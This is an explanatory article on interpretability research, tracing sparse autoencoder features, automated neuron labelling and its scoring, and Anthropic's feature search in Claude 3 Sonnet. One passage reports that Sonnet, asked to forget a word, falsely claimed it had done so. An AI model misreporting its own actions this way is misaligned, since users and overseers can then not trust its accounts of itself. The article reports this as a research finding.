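The autoencoder would have added little if one of the 512 neurons already responded to Arabic, so the team searched the top 20 examples of every neuron for Arabic script. They found only one, and 18 of that neuron's other 19 examples were in English. The feature's direction involves many neurons. Of these, 27 have coefficients with a magnitude of at least 0.1, and the three coefficients largest in magnitude are negative.

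Across 40 million examples, the neuron that best matched the Arabic feature was number 489, which responds to a mixture of languages other than English. Arabic accounts for only a small fraction of its activity. The same neuron also best matches the Hebrew feature, with a correlation of 0.1. Languages can share a neuron with little interference because a passage is rarely in two of them. Someone who studied only the neurons would almost certainly have missed both features.

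Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, checked this more broadly in a replication that Bricken and colleagues summarize alongside their paper. Nanda trained an autoencoder on another one-layer model and found that 92% of the learned features were spread over many neurons. Single neurons accounted well for 4% of the features, and groups of two to ten neurons for another 4%. But more than half the features in that dictionary fired extremely rarely, and nobody could explain what they were for.

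### The same feature in a second model

The researchers trained a second transformer in the same way as the first but from different random starting weights, and trained a matching dictionary on it. The feature in that dictionary closest to the Arabic feature had an activation correlation of 0.91 with it and was more specific at low activation strengths. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a feature and its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

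The two Arabic features are much less similar in their effects on the logits, with a correlation of only 0.23. Both strongly promote Arabic tokens, but their small effects on the rest of the vocabulary look unrelated. The team thinks these small effects are interference from other features, and that they do little harm because they mostly fall on tokens that were already improbable. This is supported by an extreme case, in which two features that fire on abbreviations of journal names in citations have an activation correlation of 0.98 but negatively correlated logit effects. The only token that either one strongly promotes is the full stop that comes next.

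Comparing two models with the same design and training text is a weak test of whether features are universal, as the researchers acknowledge, because similar features might only reflect patterns in the text. To check, they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the first model and trained an autoencoder on the scrambled version. The autoencoder produced many features that fire on a single token, such as "file", and others that fire on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical text. The researchers could not make sense of the second group. So the training text alone does not account for the features of the trained model.

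### Where a feature and its proxy disagree

The other three features went through similar tests, with these results:

| Feature | Correlation with its proxy | Correlation with its counterpart in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

A low figure in the middle column can reflect a poor feature or a poor proxy. For DNA, the proxy treats a sequence as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G. When the researchers examined a sample of cases where the feature and the proxy disagreed, the feature was right in all but two. For example, the proxy did not count "TGG AGT" as DNA because of the space. The feature also fired on the punctuation just before the sequence in "5'-TCT", where "5'" is standard notation for one end of a DNA strand. Ablating the feature there made the model worse at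 predicting the letters that followed.

The base64 proxy has the opposite problem, because it is too broad. It gives high scores to hexadecimal strings, which use only the digits and the letters A to F, but the base64 feature mostly doesn't fire on them. A separate feature, number 3817, does. The proxy's false positives led the team to this feature, much as the gaps in the Arabic feature had led them to another.

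These examples make it hard to trust the correlations alone. Someone who saw only the 0.38 might have discarded the base64 feature, even though much of the mismatch came from the definition of base64 that the researchers had given the computer.

### One base64 feature becomes three

The smallest dictionary, with 512 features, has one feature that fires on all base64 text. The 4,096-feature dictionary has three base64 features, and the 16,384-feature dictionary has many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. The split into three features looked like a fault at first, because they all promote largely the same tokens.

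Two of them were fairly easy to tell apart. One fires mostly on letters and the other on digits, and the digit feature gives much less support to another digit coming next. This is because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so the token after a single-digit token cannot begin with a digit.

The third feature, number 1544, followed no obvious rule. The first clue was that it responded strongly to the token ICAgICAg, which is base64 for six spaces. The team then decoded the top examples of all three features, and only those of feature 1544 contained stretches of readable text. The feature was responding to base64 that encodes ordinary text rather than images, keys or other data.

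Nobody had looked for this distinction, but it is useful for prediction. Plain English text is normally stored in ASCII, a code in which the first bit of every eight-bit byte is 0. Base64 turns each group of three bytes into four characters of six bits each. The first character in every group therefore also begins with a 0, which leaves 32 possible characters instead of 64. The label is based on top examples, so it has been tested less thoroughly than "Arabic script".

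Features for common words split too. The smallest dictionary has a feature for "the" in mathematical writing, which promotes general nouns such as "theorem" and "remainder". In a larger dictionary, a version for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and another for abstract algebra promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the". Features at one size can both divide and merge at the next, so the splits do not form a neat tree.

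Anthropic describes dictionary size as a "knob" that sets the resolution at which researchers view the model. That assumes the finer distinctions are in the model, but the sparsity penalty could produce some of them by itself. Suppose the model represents "the" and "physics text" as two directions at right angles, each at strength 1. An autoencoder with a feature for each incurs a penalty of 2λ. One with a single feature for "the in physics text", pointing along the diagonal, can rebuild the same activations at strength √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The penalty is therefore lower for a combined feature that the model does not have.

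Bricken and colleagues accept that this may be happening but suspect that the model also uses combined features to some extent. If it kept the two properties separate, it could only promote both the tokens that usually follow "the" and the tokens common in physics. A combined feature can promote exactly the nouns that follow "the" in physics, which gives sharper predictions. Their experiments did not settle the matter, and they concede that there may be no correct number of features to find.

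### Features that trigger each other

Features can also be connected through the text the model generates. The model produces one token at a time and adds each one to its input for the next step. If a feature raises the probability of a certain token and the model produces it, that token may cause another feature to fire. Bricken and colleagues compare such chains to finite state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states.

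The shortest chain is a single feature that triggers itself. For example, the base64 feature promotes base64 tokens, which make the feature fire again. Two features are enough to produce variable names like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, with one firing on the capitalized words and the other on the underscores.

Four features produce a rough version of HTML, the language of web pages, in which tag names such as "div" appear between angle brackets. The first fires on an opening bracket and promotes tag names. The second fires on a tag name and promotes a closing bracket. The third fires on the closing bracket and promotes white space. The fourth fires on white space and promotes a new opening bracket, which restarts the cycle.

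Unlike the curve circuits, these chains have no weights running directly from one feature to the next. Training did not fit the features to each other either. They work together because the training text contains brackets, tag names and spaces in that order. Someone investigating a feature can still get another lead by looking up which features fire on the tokens it promotes.

The HTML example comes from the smallest dictionary and leaves out a lot, including what happens when a tag contains a link. In a larger dictionary, the team found a chain that reproduces part of "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", a phrase from common software licences. The model had apparently memorized it, which is surprising for a network with only 512 neurons.

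### Rating a random sample

The four features were hand-picked, so the team also tested how easy a typical feature is to interpret. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated a random sample of learned features and neurons without being told which were which. The team divided the activations of each feature or neuron into 11 equal intervals, from zero to the maximum, and drew examples from across them. Jermyn formed one interpretation from all the evidence, then scored intervals separately against it. He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons.

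| What Jermyn scored | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the tokens on which the unit fires fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the tokens that the unit promotes fit it | 0–3 |
| Whether any promoted tokens that do not fit are clearly separated in strength from those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because a unit with full marks for its promoted tokens cannot also earn the separate point for tokens that do not fit. The median score was 12 for intervals of learned features and 0 for neurons. A zero meant Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about the neuron.

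This gap is very large and would probably remain even if the scoring contained a good deal of error. But it rests on one author's judgement, and the blinding may have been imperfect, since neurons fire on far more tokens than learned features do and a practised rater might notice. The result also covers only the neurons of a single tiny model, and in 2026 researchers challenged the idea that neurons in large language models are this hard to interpret.

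The team sampled the whole range because looking only at the top examples can miss a polysemantic neuron's other meanings. According to Bricken, many of the rated features were consistent at every strength, but some were consistent only over the top 60% of their range and quickly became harder to interpret below that. Most firings are in the lower part of the range. The inconsistency may arise because the autoencoder has found a direction slightly off the true one, so the feature also responds slightly to neighbouring features.

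Unlike a rating of top examples, Jermyn's rubric also covers the unit's effect on the output, through the promoted tokens. Neither tests sensitivity.

High scores can also be misleading when a feature is too simple to be of much interest. The team had Anthropic's model Claude write a label for each feature and then use the label to predict the feature's activations. On this test, the shuffled model's median feature scored higher than the trained model's. Many of the shuffled model's features fire on just one token, which makes them very easy to predict.

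### Four features out of 4,096

Four features, about one in a thousand, were given the full set of tests. The 162 units in the rating sample, some of which were neurons, were examined much more quickly. Two dozen people worked on the paper, and colleagues elsewhere in the company helped them explore the features at an event they called a "Feature Party".

One can measure how much of the MLP the dictionary captures without interpreting its features. When the team replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. With the 131,072-feature dictionary, it kept 94.5%. But these figures include contributions from features nobody has interpreted. A stricter test would replace the features' activations with ones predicted from their written labels. The team estimated that using a large language model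 to do this for 100,000 features would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for a single 4,096-token passage, at 2023 prices.

Anthropic said the next main obstacle was "engineering rather than science", meaning the work of applying the method to much larger models. For one MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, an autoencoder with 100 features per neuron would have about 20 billion parameters, and Bricken and colleagues thought training one might cost more than training the model it was meant to explain. Anthropic trained autoencoders with millions of features the following year.

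Larger dictionaries also have more features to read. Bricken's team describes this as a fundamental barrier that would remain even if sparse autoencoders solved superposition completely. They suggest that language models could do much of the reading, but doubt that leaving the understanding of AI to AI would be fully satisfying. They also mention that features may form larger structures, which researchers could study without reading every feature.

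## Labels written and tested by language models

OpenAI tried using language models to label neurons five months before Bricken and colleagues suggested that such models could do much of the reading. Cammarata, who had sorted photographs of curves by hand, proposed giving the task to GPT-4, then the company's strongest model. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) did this for all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each.

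### Explain, simulate and score

The procedure has three steps. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, who later re-ran it, describe the details in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023). To explain a neuron, the OpenAI team ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and kept the five on which the neuron fired most strongly. GPT-4 received these excerpts as a list of tokens, each followed by the neuron's activation, and wrote a short label.

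To simulate the neuron, GPT-4 received the label and some new excerpts, without the activations, and predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

score = Σ(a_i − ā)(s_i − s̄) / √( Σ(a_i − ā)² · Σ(s_i − s̄)² )

Here a_i is the neuron's activation on token i, s_i is the prediction for that token, and a bar marks an average. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and about 0 if the label does not help predict them.

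Suppose an invented neuron responds to days of the week, and the excerpt has five tokens:

| | We | met | Monday | and | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron's activation | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Prediction from "the word Monday" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction from "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The activations average 2, so they differ from their average by −2, −2, 4, −2 and 2. The predictions from "the word Monday" also average 2 and differ from it by −2, −2, 8, −2 and −2. Multiplying these differences token by token and adding the products gives 4 + 4 + 32 + 4 − 4 = 40. The squared differences add up to 32 for the activations and 80 for the predictions, so the score is 40/√(32 × 80) ≈ 0.79. The better label, "days of the week", scores 0.97 by the same calculation, but 0.79 is still a high score for a label that misses Tuesday.

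Correlation tests only whether a label predicts when the neuron fires. The team also devised an ablation score, which the course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explain. To compute it, the team replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, then did the same with the neuron's average activation. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the first change to the second, so changes of 0.3 and 1 give a score of 0.7. This took a lot of computation, so the team mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

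### Few labels scored well

OpenAI said in an announcement with the same title as the paper that the "vast majority" of the labels scored poorly, though over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, counted about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, and about 98.5% of the neurons scored below 0.72. Scores were lower in later layers and dropped sharply in larger models. OpenAI also found that most of the well-labelled neurons were uninteresting and that GPT-4 failed to explain many of the interesting ones.

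A low score can mean that the label is wrong, that the simulator used it badly, or that no short label fits the neuron. There is some evidence for each. People wrote better labels than GPT-4 did, so the low scores were partly due to GPT-4's labelling. Lee and colleagues re-ran the procedure on neurons that had originally scored above 0.35, using the weaker GPT-3.5 as the simulator, and the average score was only 0.23. Yet five of the authors rated GPT-4's labels for such neurons 4.4 out of 5 on average after comparing the labels with displays of the activations.

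Bills and colleagues searched for directions that would be easier to label than neurons, to see whether the neurons themselves were the problem. They started from random directions in layer 10, labelled each one, adjusted it to fit the simulator's predictions better, and repeated these steps. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for neurons. One would expect this if features lie in directions spread over many neurons. But the procedure tuned each direction to score well, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 XL uses these directions.

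### Labels that fit the top examples and fail elsewhere

Google researchers had already found that top examples can be misleading. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied BERT, an earlier language model whose last layer summarizes a sentence as 768 numbers (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021). They treated each number as a neuron and read the ten sentences that gave it the highest values. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions asked what a song means. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

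Neuron 221 was not unusual, since the neurons the researchers annotated showed an average of 2.5 different patterns each across four collections of text. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A common theme among a unit's top examples is therefore poor evidence that the unit represents that theme.

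Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion partly by geometry. BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to come from the same neighbourhood. Each dataset fills a different region, so its top sentences come from a different neighbourhood. The illusion may be weaker in the MLP neurons that GPT-4 labelled, which differ from BERT's sentence summaries. But GPT-4 labelled each neuron from only five top examples, all from one dataset.

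Huang and colleagues checked the labels that had scored best. They drew 300 at random from the 1,700 with scores of at least 0.8. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. On average the neurons fired on 64% of these. Then they collected text on which each neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered it, which it did 50% of the time. In the terms used here, the labels had a sensitivity of 0.64 and a specificity of 0.50. (Huang and colleagues call these precision and recall, because they treat the label, not the neuron, as the detector.)

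One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday. Another, labelled "color-related words", fired on violet and pink but not on magenta. The test was strict because it counted any activation above zero as firing, so stray weak activations would have lowered the specificity. Some labels were also too vague to test fairly. More than 30% of all the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks.

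The labels could score well and still fail this test because Bills and colleagues computed each score on only ten excerpts, five of them top examples and five random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". This half-wrong label can get a perfect score unless "2001" appears in the excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

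Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons pass the labelled concept on to the output. Suppose a neuron carries the year in "The year after 2023 is". Giving it the activation it has in "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The researchers grouped neurons with similar labels, such as numbers, verbs or locations, and swapped the activations of more and more of them at once. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels did no better than neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept in the test sentences did far better, so neurons that carried the concept to the output did exist, but choosing by label missed them. This second failure is less damaging to the original work, because Bills and colleagues set out to describe only what makes a neuron fire.

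### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is also slow, because the simulator has to predict a number for every token. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published two simpler tests and applied them to features learned by sparse autoencoders. In one, called detection, a language model receives a feature's label and a few passages, and has to pick out the passages that make the feature fire. For each feature, the group used 20 random passages that did not make it fire and 50 that did, with five from each tenth of its activations ranked by strength.

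In fuzzing, all 70 passages make the feature fire and have words marked as responsible, but in 20 of them the wrong words are marked. The scorer has to identify which passages are marked correctly. A scorer that answered yes to everything would be right on 50 of 70 passages, or 71%, in either test. EleutherAI therefore averages the accuracy on the two kinds of passage, which gives such a scorer 50%.

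The average score on the two tests had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score. The tests sample the whole range of activation strengths, so they also showed that labels written only from the strongest examples were too narrow. Labels written from examples across the range worked better on weak activations.

Neither test is good at catching labels that are too broad. EleutherAI's example is a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" fits every firing, but the feature doesn't fire on most other uses of the word. A few random passages will seldom contain "stop", so the label passes. When the group instead had a model write ten new passages from each of 300 labels, a sizeable share of the labels did not produce passages that made the feature fire. In fuzzing, the scorer also almost never recognized the wrongly marked passages.

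The new tests greatly reduced the cost of checking labels. EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Most of the earlier cost came from checking the labels. At Claude's listed prices, writing labels for a million features costs $3,400. Scoring them by simulation would add $96,000, while detection or fuzzing adds $2,540.

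### What a feature does to the output

EleutherAI also found features that no description of the input would fit. One, in a small open model called Pythia, fires on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks that have nothing obvious in common. Its effect on the output is much clearer, as it promotes "her", "she" and "herself". The correct label is "promotes female pronouns", but this label would fail the detection test because the passages where the feature fires need not contain any.

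Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, instead based labels on how a feature affects the model's output. In one method, they multiplied the feature's direction by the matrix that produces the logits, much as Bricken and colleagues had done for the Arabic feature, and gave GPT-4o mini the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. In the other, they held the feature at a high strength on 32 random snippets of text and recorded which tokens' logits changed most. Both methods take little compute because neither requires a search for top examples.

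To test a label, the researchers steered the model with the labeled feature and with each of two random features, collecting 12 short texts per feature. A judge model then chose which of the three sets matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For learned features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the judge chose the right set 49% of the time with labels from top examples, and 57% and 55% of the time with the two kinds of output label.

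The results reversed when the task was to predict what makes a feature fire. The researchers had a language model write five sentences that fit the label and five neutral ones, and passed the label if the feature fired more strongly, on average, on the five that fit. Labels from top examples did best, but passed for only about 57% of these Gemma features. Giving the labeller both kinds of evidence generally improved results on both tests.

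The two kinds of label can also complement each other. One feature fires on text about business and competition and promotes "war". Together these suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output labels of 100 features by hand, using only labels that had passed both tests:

| How the output label compared with the input label | Share of features |
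|---|---|
| Much the same | 41% |
| A more general version of it | 23% |
| A different aspect that made sense in combination | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

Output labels can also help with features that seem dead because they never fire on the dataset. The team used the output evidence to write prompts for 1,850 such features of Gemma 2 2B and got 576 of them to fire. Only 70 of these fired on sentences written by a language model. Most of the others fired on a prompt containing only the beginning-of-text marker and one token. The experiment shows that these features can fire, but it gives little idea of what they do on ordinary text.

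*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper on EleutherAI's method, adds a score for how easy it is to interpret the effect of intervening on a feature. This score recovers some features missed by tests of when a feature fires.

### An agent that revises its own labels

All these methods ask a language model for one label from fixed evidence, whereas a researcher would try the label on new inputs and change it if it didn't fit them. OpenAI had already raised its scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and having it revise the label after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Agents can test and revise a label many times. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an agent that tests neurons in vision models by generating and editing images.

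Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a similar agent, InterpAgent, for language models. For each candidate label, a language model writes 12 prompts that should make the feature fire and 12 similar ones that should not. InterpAgent runs them through the model under study and computes seven measures. Two are versions of detection and fuzzing, and three measure how closely the label's wording matches the passages. The other two, a significance test and Cohen's d, compare the feature's activations on the two groups of prompts. Cohen's d is the difference between the average activations divided by their standard deviation.

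InterpAgent ranks the competing labels on each measure and averages the ranks. The language model then revises the label based on where it did worst, up to four times. InterpAgent can also steer with the feature, but by default this does not affect the ranking. In one such test, the researchers strengthened a feature labelled as Spanish language and culture. The continuation of the prompt "Hello, my name is" changed from a Michael at the University of Iowa to a Carlos going to study at the University of Costa Rica.

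Feature 9004 in the first layer of Gemma 2 shows how revision can correct a label. The one-shot label, "Expressions related to knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting", described the subject of the text but missed the language it was in. Prompts written from that label made the feature fire no more than control prompts did, for a Cohen's d of 0. The first revised label described informal French phrasing, and d rose to 2.24. The second revised label reached 2.53 and ranked highest overall.

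The same feature shows how noisy the test is. The third revision also described informal French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting, in almost the same words as the first, but its d was −0.72, meaning the feature fired more on the controls than on the prompts meant to activate it. With only 12 prompts in each group, the result depends heavily on which ones the language model happens to write. All four revisions kept the original label's reference to technology. Testing the feature on informal French about cooking would show whether the label should mention technology.

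InterpAgent never settled on a label for feature 12773 in layer 4. The best two were "Coding snippets and equations" and "Terms related to medical research and methodologies", and neither beat the other on every measure. Its revised labels drifted towards pharmacology, geometry and Spanish word endings, and did worse than both. InterpAgent flagged the feature as polysemantic, which may be right, but ranking the labels doesn't show how far apart they were. The coding label had a d of 13, compared with about 1 for the medical label. The medical label did better mainly on how well its wording matched the passages.

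### Whether revision improves the labels

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's main evidence that revision helps is how often a revised label ranked first. This happened for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini did the labelling, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original label had up to four rivals. If all five labels were equally good, one of the revisions would rank first 80% of the time by luck. The appendix gives the percentage of features for which each label came first:

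| Labelling model | Features | Original | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | 60 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 200 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 100 | 21.0 | 27.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 17 | 100 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
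| GPT-4o mini, layer 13 | 1,500 | 39.1 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 18.1 |

With Claude and Gemini, the original label came first for 72 of 360 features, or one in five. Claude's later revisions seem to do slightly better, but the difference is between 10 features and 14, which could easily be due to chance. With GPT-4o mini, the original label came first almost twice as often as expected by chance, and the first revision less than half as often.

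The comparison could be unfair to the revisions. InterpAgent can stop early, and an original label with fewer revisions to beat wins more often by luck. The revisions of a label are also often similar. If they always did well or badly together, the original would win about half the time by luck, so a rate of one in five would be a real improvement. The French labels suggest that revisions don't always score alike, since nearly identical wordings got very different scores. A fairer test would compare only the original label and the final one, on new prompts that neither had influenced. The win rates don't show that revision improves the typical label, though it clearly fixed some individual ones.

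InterpAgent did better on a test where people had already found the answer. OpenAI researchers had trained a small model, with most of its weights forced to zero, on Python code and had traced by hand four neurons that help it close quotation marks. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando gave InterpAgent 100 prompts for each of 16 kinds of Python syntax and had it look for neurons that distinguish one kind from another. It found two of the four neurons in under two minutes, compared with about a day for the researchers. One of the neurons it missed fires on both single and double quotes, so that neuron could not distinguish the two categories. But having separate categories for single and double quotes also put the search close to the answer from the start.

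Revision is also more expensive. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured the cost on 26 features with GPT-4o mini and estimated it for newer models from their list prices. For comparison, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) gives the cost of having people check labels for neurons in vision models, with three raters and 180 inputs per neuron. Even then, its estimates of the correlation between label and neuron had an expected error of 20% to 25%.

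| Method | Cost per label |
|---|---|
| Earlier methods, as estimated by EleutherAI | 13 cents |
| EleutherAI's labels and scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 cents |
| EleutherAI's labels and scores, Llama 3.1 | 0.09 cents |
| One label without scoring, GPT-4o mini | 0.02 cents |
| InterpAgent, GPT-4o mini | 0.61 cents |
| InterpAgent, GPT-5.4 (estimate) | 12 cents |
| Checking by people, vision neurons | $2.20 |

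The estimate for GPT-5.4 may be too low, because the same method gives about 0.2 cents for GPT-4o mini, a third of the measured cost.

### Labels from human tags

Doubts about automatic labels remain even with better language models. In a small experiment posted on a forum in 2026, a researcher had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label 40 random features of Gemma 3 27B in three ways, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the labels with detection and fuzzing. All three sets of labels scored close to chance. One set was based on the top five examples of each feature, and the test used the sixth to the fifteenth. For one feature, the top three examples were about Redbubble, an online marketplace, but the fourth looked like it came from a honey shop and the eighth was an article about an Indian bandit.

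The author couldn't tell whether the labels or the tests were at fault, and 40 features is a small sample. But both models were much stronger than GPT-4 had been in 2023, and labels written from a few top examples still failed on slightly weaker examples.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) avoid the problem by using labels people had already written. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features of Gemma 2 9B that fire often on posts with a given tag and seldom on others. Because the tags mark where a topic occurs whether or not the feature fires, the match score can reflect both specificity and sensitivity. To check the best matches, they steered the model with each feature and had GPT-4o rate how naturally the topic appeared in the output.

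The tags were good predictors of what the features do, even when Jørgensen and Hansen chose the features only by how well their firing matched the tags. An earlier benchmark had found learned features poor for steering. With the new labels and a filter for features likely to affect the output, they performed almost as well as a light form of retraining, though still worse than asking the model to include the topic. Some of the gain may come from choosing the steering strength separately for each feature, but the gain still suggests that bad labels were part of the earlier problem. However, the method keeps only the best 50 matches and can't label a feature for which nobody has created a tag.

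## The Golden Gate Bridge feature and millions of others in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic had already trained dictionaries with millions of features by July 2024, when EleutherAI brought the cost of labeling a feature below a cent. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method of Bricken and colleagues to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model, which the public was using at the time. Until then, it was unclear whether sparse autoencoders would work on a model of that size.

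### Three dictionaries

The team trained its autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model instead of on MLP neurons. The residual stream is a shorter list of numbers, which makes training cheaper, and the researchers expected to find abstract features in the middle of the model. They trained three dictionaries and counted the features that stayed silent on a sample of 10 million tokens, which researchers call dead features:

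| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A working feature for something that appears once in 50 million tokens would probably count as dead on this test, so some of the 22 million dead features in the largest dictionary may just activate rarely.

The computation needed for training is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. The team first trained many smaller autoencoders to find the best way to divide a given amount of computation between features and steps. With more computation, the best number of features and the best number of steps both increased, but the number of features increased somewhat faster. A dictionary with 32 times as many features takes 32 times as much computation to train for the same number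 of steps, and more if training runs longer. In the largest dictionary, much of that computation went into features that never fired.

Dead features turned out to be largely avoidable. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (June 2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4, and only 7% were dead. That left about 15 million live features in a dictionary half the size of Anthropic's largest. The team initialized the encoder as a copy of the decoder, so that each feature began by detecting the same direction it writes. They also added a term to the loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Without such measures, up to 90% of the features died in their tests.

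### Finding a feature worth reading

At a minute per feature, one person would need about 100 years of full-time work to read 12 million features. The Anthropic team therefore had to search for the ones it wanted, and usually did so by running a prompt through the model and looking at which features fired most strongly on a particular token. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five were features for

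1. the Golden Gate Bridge itself,
2. the word "bridge" in several languages,
3. phrases containing "Golden Gate",
4. the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and
5. landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

Labels written by Claude let the researchers see at a glance what each feature was probably about.

This kind of search can also find features nobody thought to look for. The researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it falsely replied that it had. Just before the reply, a feature for inner conflict and dilemmas was active. When the researchers set this feature to twice its maximum, Sonnet repeated the word and explained that it could not forget things.

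But the strongest features on a prompt often concern punctuation, grammar or single words. The team therefore used several prompts on the same subject, kept only the features that fired on all of them, and then removed any that also fired on a contrasting prompt. The contrast mattered most with pictures, because some features fire on almost any image. After the researchers removed the features that fired on a photograph of Taylor Swift, the strongest remaining feature on a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge was the bridge feature. The next three responded to places in San Francisco, the city's phone numbers, and landmarks and nature trails.

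Neither method shows which features the model is using to produce its answer. For that, the team used attribution, which the Circuits team had used to trace a curve neuron's activation back to its inputs. Here it runs forward, from a feature to the output. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and compared the logit of the right answer, Sacramento, with that of Albany. The attribution of feature i is

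f_i × (g · d_i)

where f_i is the feature's activation, d_i is its direction, and g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which Sacramento's lead over Albany changes as each number in the residual stream changes. Suppose one feature has an activation of 20 and g · d_i is 0.01, while another has an activation of 4 and g · d_i is 0.3. The first has an attribution of 0.2 and the second 1.2, although the first fires five times as strongly. Ablation would measure the true effect, but it takes a separate run of the model for every active feature at every position. One gradient is enough to estimate all of them.

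The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, his team. The Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activation, and the California feature 97th. Eight of the ten features with the strongest attributions were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with only three of the ten most active features. When the researchers asked about the Lakers' biggest rival instead, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as expected if the model uses them only when the answer depends on the state.

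Templeton and colleagues call this example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the method found only features close to the input or the output. They suspect that in those cases most of the computation happened before or after the middle layer, where their dictionaries could not capture it.

### Testing the Golden Gate Bridge feature

The bridge feature is number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary. All of its strongest examples mention the bridge, but the same would be true of a feature that only recognized the English words "Golden Gate". To test for this, the team took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several other languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every one. It also activated on photographs of the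 bridge, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. The researchers chose the photographs by hand, so the result doesn't show how reliably the feature responds to pictures of the bridge.

Text about a landmark, unlike Arabic script, cannot be recognized from its characters alone. To measure the feature's specificity, the team therefore had Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, rate about 1,000 pieces of text on which the feature fired. A score of 3 meant the feature cleanly identified the text, and 0 meant it was irrelevant to the whole passage. Strong activations scored very well. Weaker ones included text about other bridges, monuments and San Francisco attractions.

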